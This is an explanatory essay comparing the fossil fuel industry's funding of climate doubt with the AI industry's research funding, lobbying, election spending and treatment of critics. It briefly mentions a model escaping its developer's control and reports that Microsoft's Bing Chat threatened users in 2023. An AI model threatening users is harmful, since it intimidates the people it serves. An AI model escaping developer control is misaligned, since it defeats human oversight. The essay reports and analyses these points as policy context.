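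Rules for AI differ in the same way. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. These reminders may help a lonely teenager, but they will do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon, because they change only what appears on the screen. Trippenbach and colleagues give age restrictions and parental controls as similar examples, and warn that such measures could satisfy the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with larger risks.

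A law that required companies to test their models before release and let independent auditors check the results could help with future harms as well as present ones. Legislators might pass it because of suicides linked to chatbots. The regulator would then need the legal power to delay a release and staff who understand the models, and it could use both if a model turned out to be good at designing pathogens.

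A law written in response to a suicide might require tests only of how a chatbot treats distressed users, and a model could pass all of them and still be dangerous in other ways. Legislators would have to include severe risks in the required tests or let the regulator add them later. They would also have to decide whether the law covers models that a company uses internally, since a model could escape its developer's control before release.

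## How did the fossil fuel industry fund doubt?

Climate change is hard to explain, and many fossil fuel companies did not want the public to understand it. From the late 1980s, they paid for advertisements, experts and research groups that made the evidence of harm look weaker or more disputed than it was.

Fossil fuel companies learned to spread doubt partly from tobacco companies. In 1969, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." A company that spreads doubt only has to keep the question of safety open, not prove that its product is safe. Since every science has gaps, it can do much of this without telling a direct lie.

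Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that journalists obtained or courts ordered companies to hand over. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, warn that historians can't always take such documents at face value, because some employees wrote their memos expecting a court to read them. Exxon's first memos on climate change are less likely to have been written this way, because they date from decades before the present lawsuits.

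### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon began serious research on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s and fitted a supertanker with instruments to measure how much of the gas the oceans absorb. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers for forecasts of global temperature in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They found 16 projections in 12 documents dated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

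The researchers scored these projections using the method Hausfather and colleagues had applied to academic ones, first on warming per decade and then on warming for a given forcing. Ten of the 16 matched observations on the first measure (63 percent) and 12 on the second (75 percent). Some documents gave high, middle and low emissions cases, which are not really independent, so the researchers also counted each set of projections once. Ten of 12 then matched on the first measure (83 percent) and nine on the second (75 percent). The paper's headline figure of "63 to 83%" is the range of these four results.

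The paper also gave each projection a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no warming)

A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and a forecast that is no more accurate than assuming no change scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67 percent, compared with 69 percent for academic and government models. The three scenarios that James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

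Some projections passed partly because their error bars were wide, and the earliest one, from 1977, predicted far too much warming. Much of this science was never secret, since five of the 12 documents were published papers. Supran and colleagues are not neutral. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the group received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has campaigned against ExxonMobil. But anyone can check the arithmetic against the documents.

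The study claims that Exxon knew about as much as other scientists did. Exxon's researchers reported a similar amount of uncertainty, about 21 percent either way compared with 16 percent for academics, and they never suggested that the warming might not happen. An ExxonMobil spokesman, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*, called it "not a credible thesis" that the company had definitive knowledge before the world's scientists. He was right, and nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known how well its forecasts would turn out, but the study doesn't claim otherwise.

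### "Emphasize the uncertainty"

In 1988, the year Hansen testified, an Exxon memo set out a public position for the company, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Its executives did so for the next 25 years. Supran and colleagues quote Lee Raymond, who wrote in 2000, as chief executive, that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Exxon had itself projected in 1982 that warming would be 1.3°C greater at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450. In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of those two concentrations would differ, because the models were "not that good".

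Company scientists had also estimated when people would be able to detect human-caused warming. The median estimate in 11 documents from 1979 to 1985 was the year 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC reported a human influence in 1995. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still telling the public that uncertainty limited its ability to determine the human role in warming.

Much of the public message ran in the *New York Times* as paid essays laid out to look like opinion columns. The Intercept (2019) lists titles such as "Apocalypse no" and "Climate change: a degree of uncertainty". *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared these advertisements with ExxonMobil's internal documents and scientific papers, 187 texts in all. Among those that took a position, about 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers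 acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12 percent of the advertisements did, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil had dismissed earlier reporting on its documents as "deliberately cherry-picked" and told critics to read them for themselves. The two researchers took up this challenge, as they explain in Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*. The company then objected that their study treated Exxon and Mobil as one firm, although they were rivals until they merged in 1999. This criticism of the comparison is fair, because Exxon did most of the early science and Mobil placed most of the early advertisements. But it does not apply to statements made by the merged company, such as those of Raymond in 2000 and Tillerson in 2015.

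Companies also cited uncertainty as a reason to do more research before acting. In October 1997, weeks before governments met in Kyoto, Mobil ran an advertisement calling the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" that could harm economies. Requests for more research sound responsible, and scientists make them too. But Mobil did not say how much certainty would be enough, so its argument could justify waiting indefinitely.

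### Recruited experts and front groups

People distrust oil companies on climate science, so the industry needed others to express its doubts. In 1991 a group of coal and electricity companies set up the Information Council on the Environment. Its goal, according to planning papers that soon leaked, was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The group recruited three sceptical scientists as spokesmen and tested advertisements in a few small cities on audiences that included less-educated older men.

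The Global Climate Coalition was much larger. Oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations founded it in 1989, under a name that did not reveal their involvement. In a briefing paper in the early 1990s, the coalition told legislators and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases was "not well understood". In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in a draft that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". They also explained why the main sceptical theories were unconvincing, but the coalition left that part out of the final version. When Andrew Revkin reported this in the *New York Times* in 2009, a former leader of the coalition told him that its leaders had not known of any difference between their advisers' views and the public campaign.

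In 1996 the coalition accused Ben Santer, a lead author of the IPCC's latest report, of "scientific cleansing" because he had edited his chapter after a meeting with governments. Santer had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the panel's rules required. The physicist Frederick Seitz repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal*. Seitz's past presidency of the National Academy of Sciences impressed readers who did not know that he had never worked on climate, or that he had helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute research money.

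In April 1998, a few months after the Kyoto conference, the American Petroleum Institute gathered about a dozen people to plan a campaign. Some worked for Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern, and others for conservative think tanks. They wrote in their draft that victory would come when uncertainty about climate science became part of the "conventional wisdom". They proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, brief journalists and teachers, and spend $5 million on a centre that would supply sceptical information.

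The *New York Times* published details of the plan that month, when the institute had not yet approved it. The public record does not show that anyone carried it out as written. But ExxonMobil financed several of the think tanks involved, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counted almost $16 million in grants from the company to 43 sceptical groups between 1998 and 2005.

Belonging to a group also lets a company deny that it spread doubt itself. Suncor, a Canadian oil company, told a court in 2020 that it had "never denied climate change". Dembicki (2026) found in *Suncor Helped Lead Climate Denial Group Spreading 'Uncertainties'* that a Suncor employee sat on the board of the Petroleum Communication Foundation. In December 1997, the foundation sent out speaking notes that described experts as "divided" on whether humans were to blame. Suncor's statement may be accurate, but a reader of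 those notes would not have known that oil companies governed the foundation.

### What did the opposition cost?

The sociologist Robert Brulle made the best-known attempt to track the funding. In a 2013 study, he identified 91 American think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that opposed action on climate change and examined their tax records for 2003 to 2010. Together they had an income of just over $900 million a year. He also traced $558 million in grants to them from 140 foundations over the eight years.

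Journalists often misread the first figure. A *Guardian* headline reported that conservative groups spent up to $1 billion a year fighting action on climate change, but Brulle had added up the groups' entire budgets. One of them, the Heritage Foundation, also works on taxes, defence and health care. Tax records do not show how much a group spends on each subject.

The second figure is firmer but covers only foundation grants, which were less than a tenth of the groups' income. Most of the grants came from conservative foundations, which did not sell oil and may have opposed regulation on principle. The figure omits most gifts from individuals and direct payments from companies, which do not have to disclose them. Traceable grants from ExxonMobil's foundation and the Koch family's foundations fell after about 2007. Over the same years, a fund called Donors Trust grew to provide about a quarter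 of all traceable grants. Because the fund conceals its contributors' names, outsiders cannot tell whether the same donors were giving through it.

Brulle's work shows that the opposition was large and well financed, but it can't show how much was spent on spreading climate doubt or how much of that money came from fossil fuel companies.

### False balance in the newspapers

Reporters gave the sceptics a much larger audience than any think tank could reach alone. American journalists are trained to quote both sides of a dispute, and a reporter on deadline who had quoted an IPCC author could find an opposing view with one call to a think tank. Readers saw two experts disagree and could not tell that one spoke for almost the whole field.

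In 2004 Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff measured this practice, known as false balance, in a sample of 636 articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural. Another 35 percent included both but emphasised the human role, and 6 percent emphasised doubt. Only 6 percent presented the human contribution alone, although the IPCC had reported a human influence since 1995.

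The practice has since declined. A follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff found that American newspaper coverage in 2005 and 2006 no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus. Lucy McAllister and colleagues examined almost 5,000 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. They found that 90 percent represented the human role in climate change accurately, though conservative papers did worse. These studies cover print, and cable news coverage may have been very different.

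### From doubt to delay

Industry groups always used other arguments alongside doubt. In 1997 the Global Climate Coalition helped pay for a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto treaty with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work", which viewers could agree with even if they accepted every finding of the IPCC. As doubt became harder to defend, industry groups turned mainly to arguments about cost and futility. ExxonMobil announced in 2008 that it would stop funding several groups whose views on climate change might distract from the discussion of energy.

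In a 2022 paper, the historian Benjamin Franta traced many of the cost estimates for climate policies to a small group of economic consultants whom the petroleum industry had hired since the early 1990s to produce them. Their models left out the damage that cutting emissions would prevent, and they tended to assume that clean energy would stay expensive, which raised the estimated cost of the cuts. Politicians and reporters often presented the results as independent.

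When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, he cited one such estimate, a forecast by the consultancy NERA that the agreement could eliminate 2.7 million American jobs by 2025. Two business groups had commissioned the study. NERA responded that it had not weighed the agreement's costs against its benefits and had modelled only one hypothetical way of meeting the American pledge.

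A study that counts only a policy's costs can't show whether the policy is worthwhile, but it can be useful if readers know what it leaves out. An estimate also isn't wrong just because industry paid for it. William Nordhaus recommended starting emissions cuts slowly for reasons unrelated to oil companies, and a critic who dismissed every high cost estimate as propaganda would have missed a real argument about discounting.

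In *Discourses of Climate Delay* (2020), William Lamb and colleagues catalogued the newer arguments, which justify doing little about climate change without denying that it is real. They identified 12, in four groups.

| Type of argument | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | BP promoted a calculator in the 2000s that invited people to work out their own "carbon footprint" | A household can't choose how its country generates electricity |
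| Push solutions that change little | ExxonMobil advertised research on fuel from algae for years, then ended it without a commercial product | Oil sales continue while the research goes on |
| Emphasise the downsides | A carbon tax will hurt poor families | The government could return the money to them |
| Surrender | It is too late to prevent a catastrophe | Every fraction of a degree avoided reduces the harm |

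Different people make these arguments. Oil companies rarely claim all is lost, while some frightened environmentalists do. Lamb and colleagues accept that many of the arguments start from legitimate concerns, which makes their catalogue easy to misuse. Someone who says a fuel tax will hurt poor families may be stalling, or may want the government to design a better tax. Opponents can find out by asking which policy that person would support.

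### Did the doubt work?

Messages that cast doubt on climate science can change what people believe, at least briefly. In a 2017 experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, Americans who read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Others read about a petition supposedly signed by 31,000 sceptical scientists and lowered their estimates by 9 points. Those who read both hardly changed their estimates, so the petition cancelled the effect of the accurate information.

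It is much harder to show that years of such messages changed national opinion. Researchers can't observe an America in which companies spread no doubt, and opinion also moved with recessions, the weather and party politics.

In March 2001, President George W. Bush told four senators in a letter that he opposed the Kyoto treaty because it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy. He also refused to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, partly because of "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". According to briefing notes for a State Department official who met the Global Climate Coalition that June, the group had influenced Bush's decision on Kyoto. But the treaty already had little chance in the Senate. In 1997 senators, including many who accepted the science, had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would harm the economy or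 set no limits for developing countries.

Ordinary lobbying also explains a lot. Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel, transport and electricity companies far outspent environmental groups. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that a 2009 bill to cap American emissions would have had a 55 percent chance of becoming law without lobbying, and had a 42 percent chance with it. Companies can lobby without disputing any science, for example by telling a senator how many jobs in her state depend on coal.

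Voters also have reasons of their own to resist climate policy. In 2018, France cancelled a planned fuel tax rise after weeks of protests, mostly by people who objected to the cost rather than the science. That November, voters in Washington State, one of the more environmentally minded states in America, rejected a fee on carbon emissions. Oil companies had spent about $31 million opposing it, mainly with arguments about cost and unfair exemptions.

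The doubt campaign probably delayed American climate policy, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how long. Its main effect may have been to let politicians who already opposed climate laws cite scientific uncertainty as a respectable reason to refuse them. If the companies had never disputed the science, they would still have fought the laws, and might often have won. Delay was also worth a lot to them, because each year of it was another year of selling fuel without a carbon price.

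### The lawsuits

American states, cities and counties have tried for nine years to make oil companies pay for the deception, in suits modelled partly on those against tobacco companies. Many claim damages for floods, fires and heat, while others accuse companies of misleading consumers or investors. Massachusetts has sued ExxonMobil, alleging that it misled both, and the company denies the allegations. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reported in October that the state's latest filings include previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations.

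ExxonMobil has already won one trial, in 2019, over New York's accusation that it misled investors about how it accounted for future climate rules. New York dropped its fraud claims at the end of the trial, as ExxonMobil (2020) pointed out in a court filing, and the judge then rejected the remaining claims. The case concerned the company's accounts, not its advertisements, so it did not settle whether the company had deceived the public about the science.

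The suits for climate damages depend heavily on a case now before the US Supreme Court, *Suncor v. Boulder*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018 under state law. The companies argue that only federal law can govern harm from emissions that cross state and national borders. Colorado's supreme court rejected that argument five to two in May 2025, and the companies appealed. According to Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars, none of the dozens of similar cases has gone to trial.

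The justices heard arguments on 5 October 2026. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several of them doubted the companies' broadest claim, that the structure of the Constitution bars such suits. Boulder's lawyer said the case was "about deception", but in much of the questioning the justices treated it as a dispute over pollution, where earlier rulings limit what states can do. The Trump administration supports the companies and argues that the federal Clean Air Act overrides Boulder's claims. That argument became more awkward in February. The law firm Jenner & Block notes that the Environmental Protection Agency then withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for its climate rules under the Act.

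The court may also decide that it took the case too early, since Colorado's courts have not reached a final judgment. Boulder's suit would then continue in Colorado's courts. It would also continue if the justices tied four to four, which is possible because Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027. In Oregon, a judge allowed a $51 billion suit by Multnomah County (2026) to proceed in November, after denying all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss it.

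If the Supreme Court rules only that Colorado can't apply its law to emissions from other states, Boulder could still pursue its claims about deception. It would then face the same difficulty as the historians. To win damages for a wildfire, it would have to persuade a court that the companies' statements led people to burn more oil and gas, and that the extra emissions contributed to the fire. A broad ruling for the companies would end most of these suits before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so the public might never see them.

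## Is the AI industry doing the same?

Historians learned from documents that came out decades later what Exxon's scientists had told its executives. AI companies are younger, and courts have so far forced them to release few internal documents. Anyone comparing the two industries therefore has to rely mostly on what AI companies do in public, such as paying for research, lobbying and funding campaigns. Much of this looks like what oil companies did. One difference is that several AI executives have publicly warned that their product might end civilisation, which oil executives did not do.

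### Counting capture in the news

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns that can lead to capture, from lobbying and political donations to "hyping technologies", and then looked for them in 100 news articles.

The team drew 25 of its 100 articles at random from a pool that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the British AI summit of 2023, the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the AI summits in South Korea in 2024 and France in 2025. Two team members read each article separately and marked the patterns they saw. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44, and had no patterns in common for 35. They then discussed their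 disagreements and dropped any pattern they could not agree on. This left 249 instances, with none in 11 of the Reuters reports.

The study doesn't show how common capture is, as Birhane and her colleagues acknowledge. They found lobbying in 10 of the 25 forum articles but only about 2 of the 75 from Reuters. People who study capture tend to share articles about it, so the forum sample was bound to contain many examples. The Reuters figure is probably too low, because companies do most of their lobbying in private. The low initial agreement also suggests that identifying the patterns takes a lot of judgment. One pattern is a government repeating an industry argument, but a minister may sincerely believe that regulation slows innovation. The patterns are most useful as a list of things to check, each of which needs its own evidence.

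### Who pays for AI research?

In 2020 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. According to *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), they found that 88 percent of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities, and 97 percent of those working on ethics, had at some point worked for a large technology company or taken money from one. These percentages are high partly because the definition is broad enough to count a professor who spent a year at Google long ago the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google's grants.

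Funding can distort a field even if nobody changes a result to please a donor. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can fund scientists whose views already suit it and let them work freely. Those scientists then publish more and win promotion, and their views become more prominent. Research funded by drug companies reports better results for their products, and tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. This evidence from other industries makes it reasonable to suspect that company money has changed what AI researchers conclude, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not test this.

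AI safety philanthropy can have the same effect. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded AI safety groups for years. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that it has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. A foundation that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously will tend to fund researchers who agree, and they too will publish more and win promotion. Most foundations don't sell a product that regulators might restrict, which is a good reason to worry less about their money, but Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic weaken that reason.

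### What companies know and what they publish

University scientists could measure carbon dioxide and temperature without Exxon's help, but outsiders who study AI often need data that only the developer has. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world in which oil companies alone had the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate and could legally keep it private.

Most of the examples come from social media. Meta's researchers used a lenient standard of statistical significance when they reported that Facebook benefited users' well-being. When they worked with outside researchers to study possible harms to the 2020 election, they used a stricter one. That study found 2.6 percent fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform, a result that would have been significant by the first standard but not the second. Each choice is defensible, since researchers who test many outcomes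 should correct for chance findings, but together the choices make benefits easier to find than harms.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Other developers might have learned from such a report, but Microsoft had no commercial reason to write one.

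A more recent dispute concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*. METR estimated from the company's internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration.

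Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. This may be true, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't judge how much each reason mattered without seeing the evidence.

This resembles the Exxon case in that the company knew more than the public and its own report gave a milder picture. But Anthropic gave METR access and could not stop it from publishing an unfavourable conclusion, so the public learned of the understatement within about three months. METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since a company can understate a trend because it chose a poor measure or waited for better data.

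### "More research is needed"

Some technology companies ask for more research before anyone regulates them, as tobacco and oil companies did. In a March 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addicting users, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

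Casper and colleagues see the same danger in calls for "evidence-based AI policy". They quote three passages without naming the sources and invite readers to guess which ones concern AI. The passages are hard to tell apart, though one is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action and one from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues also point out that a widely read article calling for evidence-based policy did not disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.

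It is fair to criticize undisclosed interests, but similar wording isn't evidence of bad faith, because someone who honestly thinks the evidence is weak will write much the same thing as someone who is stalling. Casper and his colleagues accept this, and caution that the people calling for more evidence are a varied group who often disagree.

Weak evidence can also lead to bad rules. Suppose a government feared that criminals would misuse powerful AI models and banned companies from releasing them for anyone to download. If the fear proved wrong, the ban would have stopped independent researchers from studying the models and left the market to a few large companies. The ban might also be hard to repeal. The article with 17 authors recommended a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, which is a reasonable distinction.

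Casper and his colleagues propose an approach that both sides could accept. They separate substantive rules, which limit what a company may build or sell, from process rules, which require steps such as assessing risks and keeping records. Process rules produce the evidence that the sceptics want, and they do less damage if the danger turns out to be small. A company that asks for more evidence but opposes every rule that would help collect it invites suspicion of stalling. Its critics should also be able to say what evidence would persuade them that a rule is unnecessary.

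### Lobbying in public and in private

Some scholars fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else has the staff to match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to American federal agencies. They used a language model to extract every source cited in the comments.

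They found little support for the fear. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses offered less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But a comment with few citations can still be influential. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. A company that can get a meeting with an official also has less need to write to the agency.

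In June 2023 *TIME* published a document that OpenAI had privately sent to EU officials the year before, asking them not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. By the time it was published, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the US Senate to regulate AI. The two requests are compatible, since Altman was mainly concerned about much more capable systems. They also suited OpenAI, which was asking for strict rules on future products and lighter ones on the product it was selling.

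### Election money on both sides

AI money entered American elections on a large scale in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which raised a huge fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later with support from Anthropic. This already differs from the climate record, where oil companies did not finance a large campaign for strict regulation of oil.

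The table below draws on *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Dario Amodei also gave $1 million to the network |
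| What it wants | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Binding safety rules for frontier AI developers |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Neither network makes its backers obvious to voters, and the names of the party arms don't mention AI. American Mission paid about $372,000 for an advertisement that praised a Republican candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). A voter could have watched it without learning that AI investors wanted Gober in Congress. The Global Climate Coalition's name similarly hid the involvement of oil companies.

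Public First's finances are also hard to follow because its nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Yet Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single reporting period. That money may have come from other donors. But even if the nonprofit fully complies with Anthropic's restriction, the restriction may make little difference, because the gift can fund the nonprofit's other work and free other donors' money for elections.

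Leading the Future and its affiliates announced by April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Using election filings, Gage counts $27.9 million of direct election spending by the industry's side and $44.4 million by safety groups and others who favour strict rules. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. The filings do not cover everything a network pays for, and the announced total may include pledges that never arrived. Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. The industry's side therefore raised more money but spent less on candidates, so the fundraising totals alone gave a misleading picture of the contest.

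### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a candidate who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) put the pro-safety side's total at $19 million, apparently because it included allied groups.

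Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents by about two to one. But Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally. Lasher told the companies "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you" in his victory speech.

The primary may have mattered more as a warning to other politicians. A state legislator who sees $8 million spent against someone who wrote an AI law might decide not to write one, and nobody would know. The spending also had the opposite effect on some people. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early activity prompted him to start donating to candidates who took AI risks seriously.

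### What the money achieved in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races over the cycle, according to a tally that Stan reports. Leading the Future entered three competitive races in November and lost all three. It spent the most in South Carolina, putting $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats whom Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost. Two newer groups that campaign against AI industry influence, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed 10 candidates between them in November, and all 10 lost.

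These results follow party lines closely. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so almost any group that backed Democrats or attacked Republicans could have claimed success. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The Center for AI Safety had an interest in claiming a victory, but in its newsletter, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described AI's effect on the congressional results as unclear. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local contests.

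Win rates can mislead even in an ordinary year. Fairshake reported that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Backing a safe candidate can still be a sensible investment, because a representative may remember who supported her, but her victory doesn't show that the money won the seat.

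### Pressure on critics

The climate scientist Ben Santer's accusers attacked him in newspapers, but AI companies have more direct ways to put pressure on their critics, several of whom have worked for them. In 2020 Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who had helped expose the failings of face-analysis software, after she resisted its demand to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. Google maintained that she had resigned. In 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the shares of former employees who criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's shares, apologised, and dropped the terms.

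Companies have also put pressure on outsiders. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI served legal demands on several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of them, complained that the company had asked for his messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. The lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to ask about funding, but its request for messages about a bill went well beyond that.

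The latest case is harder to judge. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

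Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages. A company needs to protect some secrets, and even a researcher with good motives can break a reasonable rule. But the researchers' colleagues have to decide what to tell evaluators without knowing exactly what the three did wrong, and many will probably say less. The public would then learn less about AI risks, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

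### Why would a company warn about its own product?

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, all called for AI development to slow down. People who follow the industry have explained such warnings in three main ways.

The simplest explanation for the executives' warnings is that they believe them. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit show that he took the idea seriously in private too. That May he told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. These emails largely match Altman's public statements, unlike Exxon's private documents, which contradicted what the company said publicly. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in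 2023 so that he could speak freely, gives similar warnings and has no company to promote.

But the executives have kept building the technology. In March 2023 Musk signed a letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he launched xAI that July. Executives usually argue that if one company stopped, less careful rivals would overtake it. This could be true, and it would explain why they want governments to slow everyone down together, but it is also a convenient belief for someone who wants to carry on.

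The second view is that the warnings are marketing or a way to distract regulators. A product powerful enough to destroy the world may impress investors. Kayser-Bril argues that executives began to emphasise future dangers in 2023, when politicians were discussing present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the executives' extinction warning that September, praised voluntary rules designed by AI companies moments later, and afterwards pushed to weaken the AI Act.

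The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril has no document showing that any executive planned it. He doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked. The final AI Act also added duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which would be a surprising result if the warnings were a campaign to avoid regulation. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, extinction headlines did not much reduce people's concern about immediate harms. By autumn 2026 the warnings had also become a political problem for the industry. Curi reports that they were one reason candidates found it awkward to accept AI companies' money.

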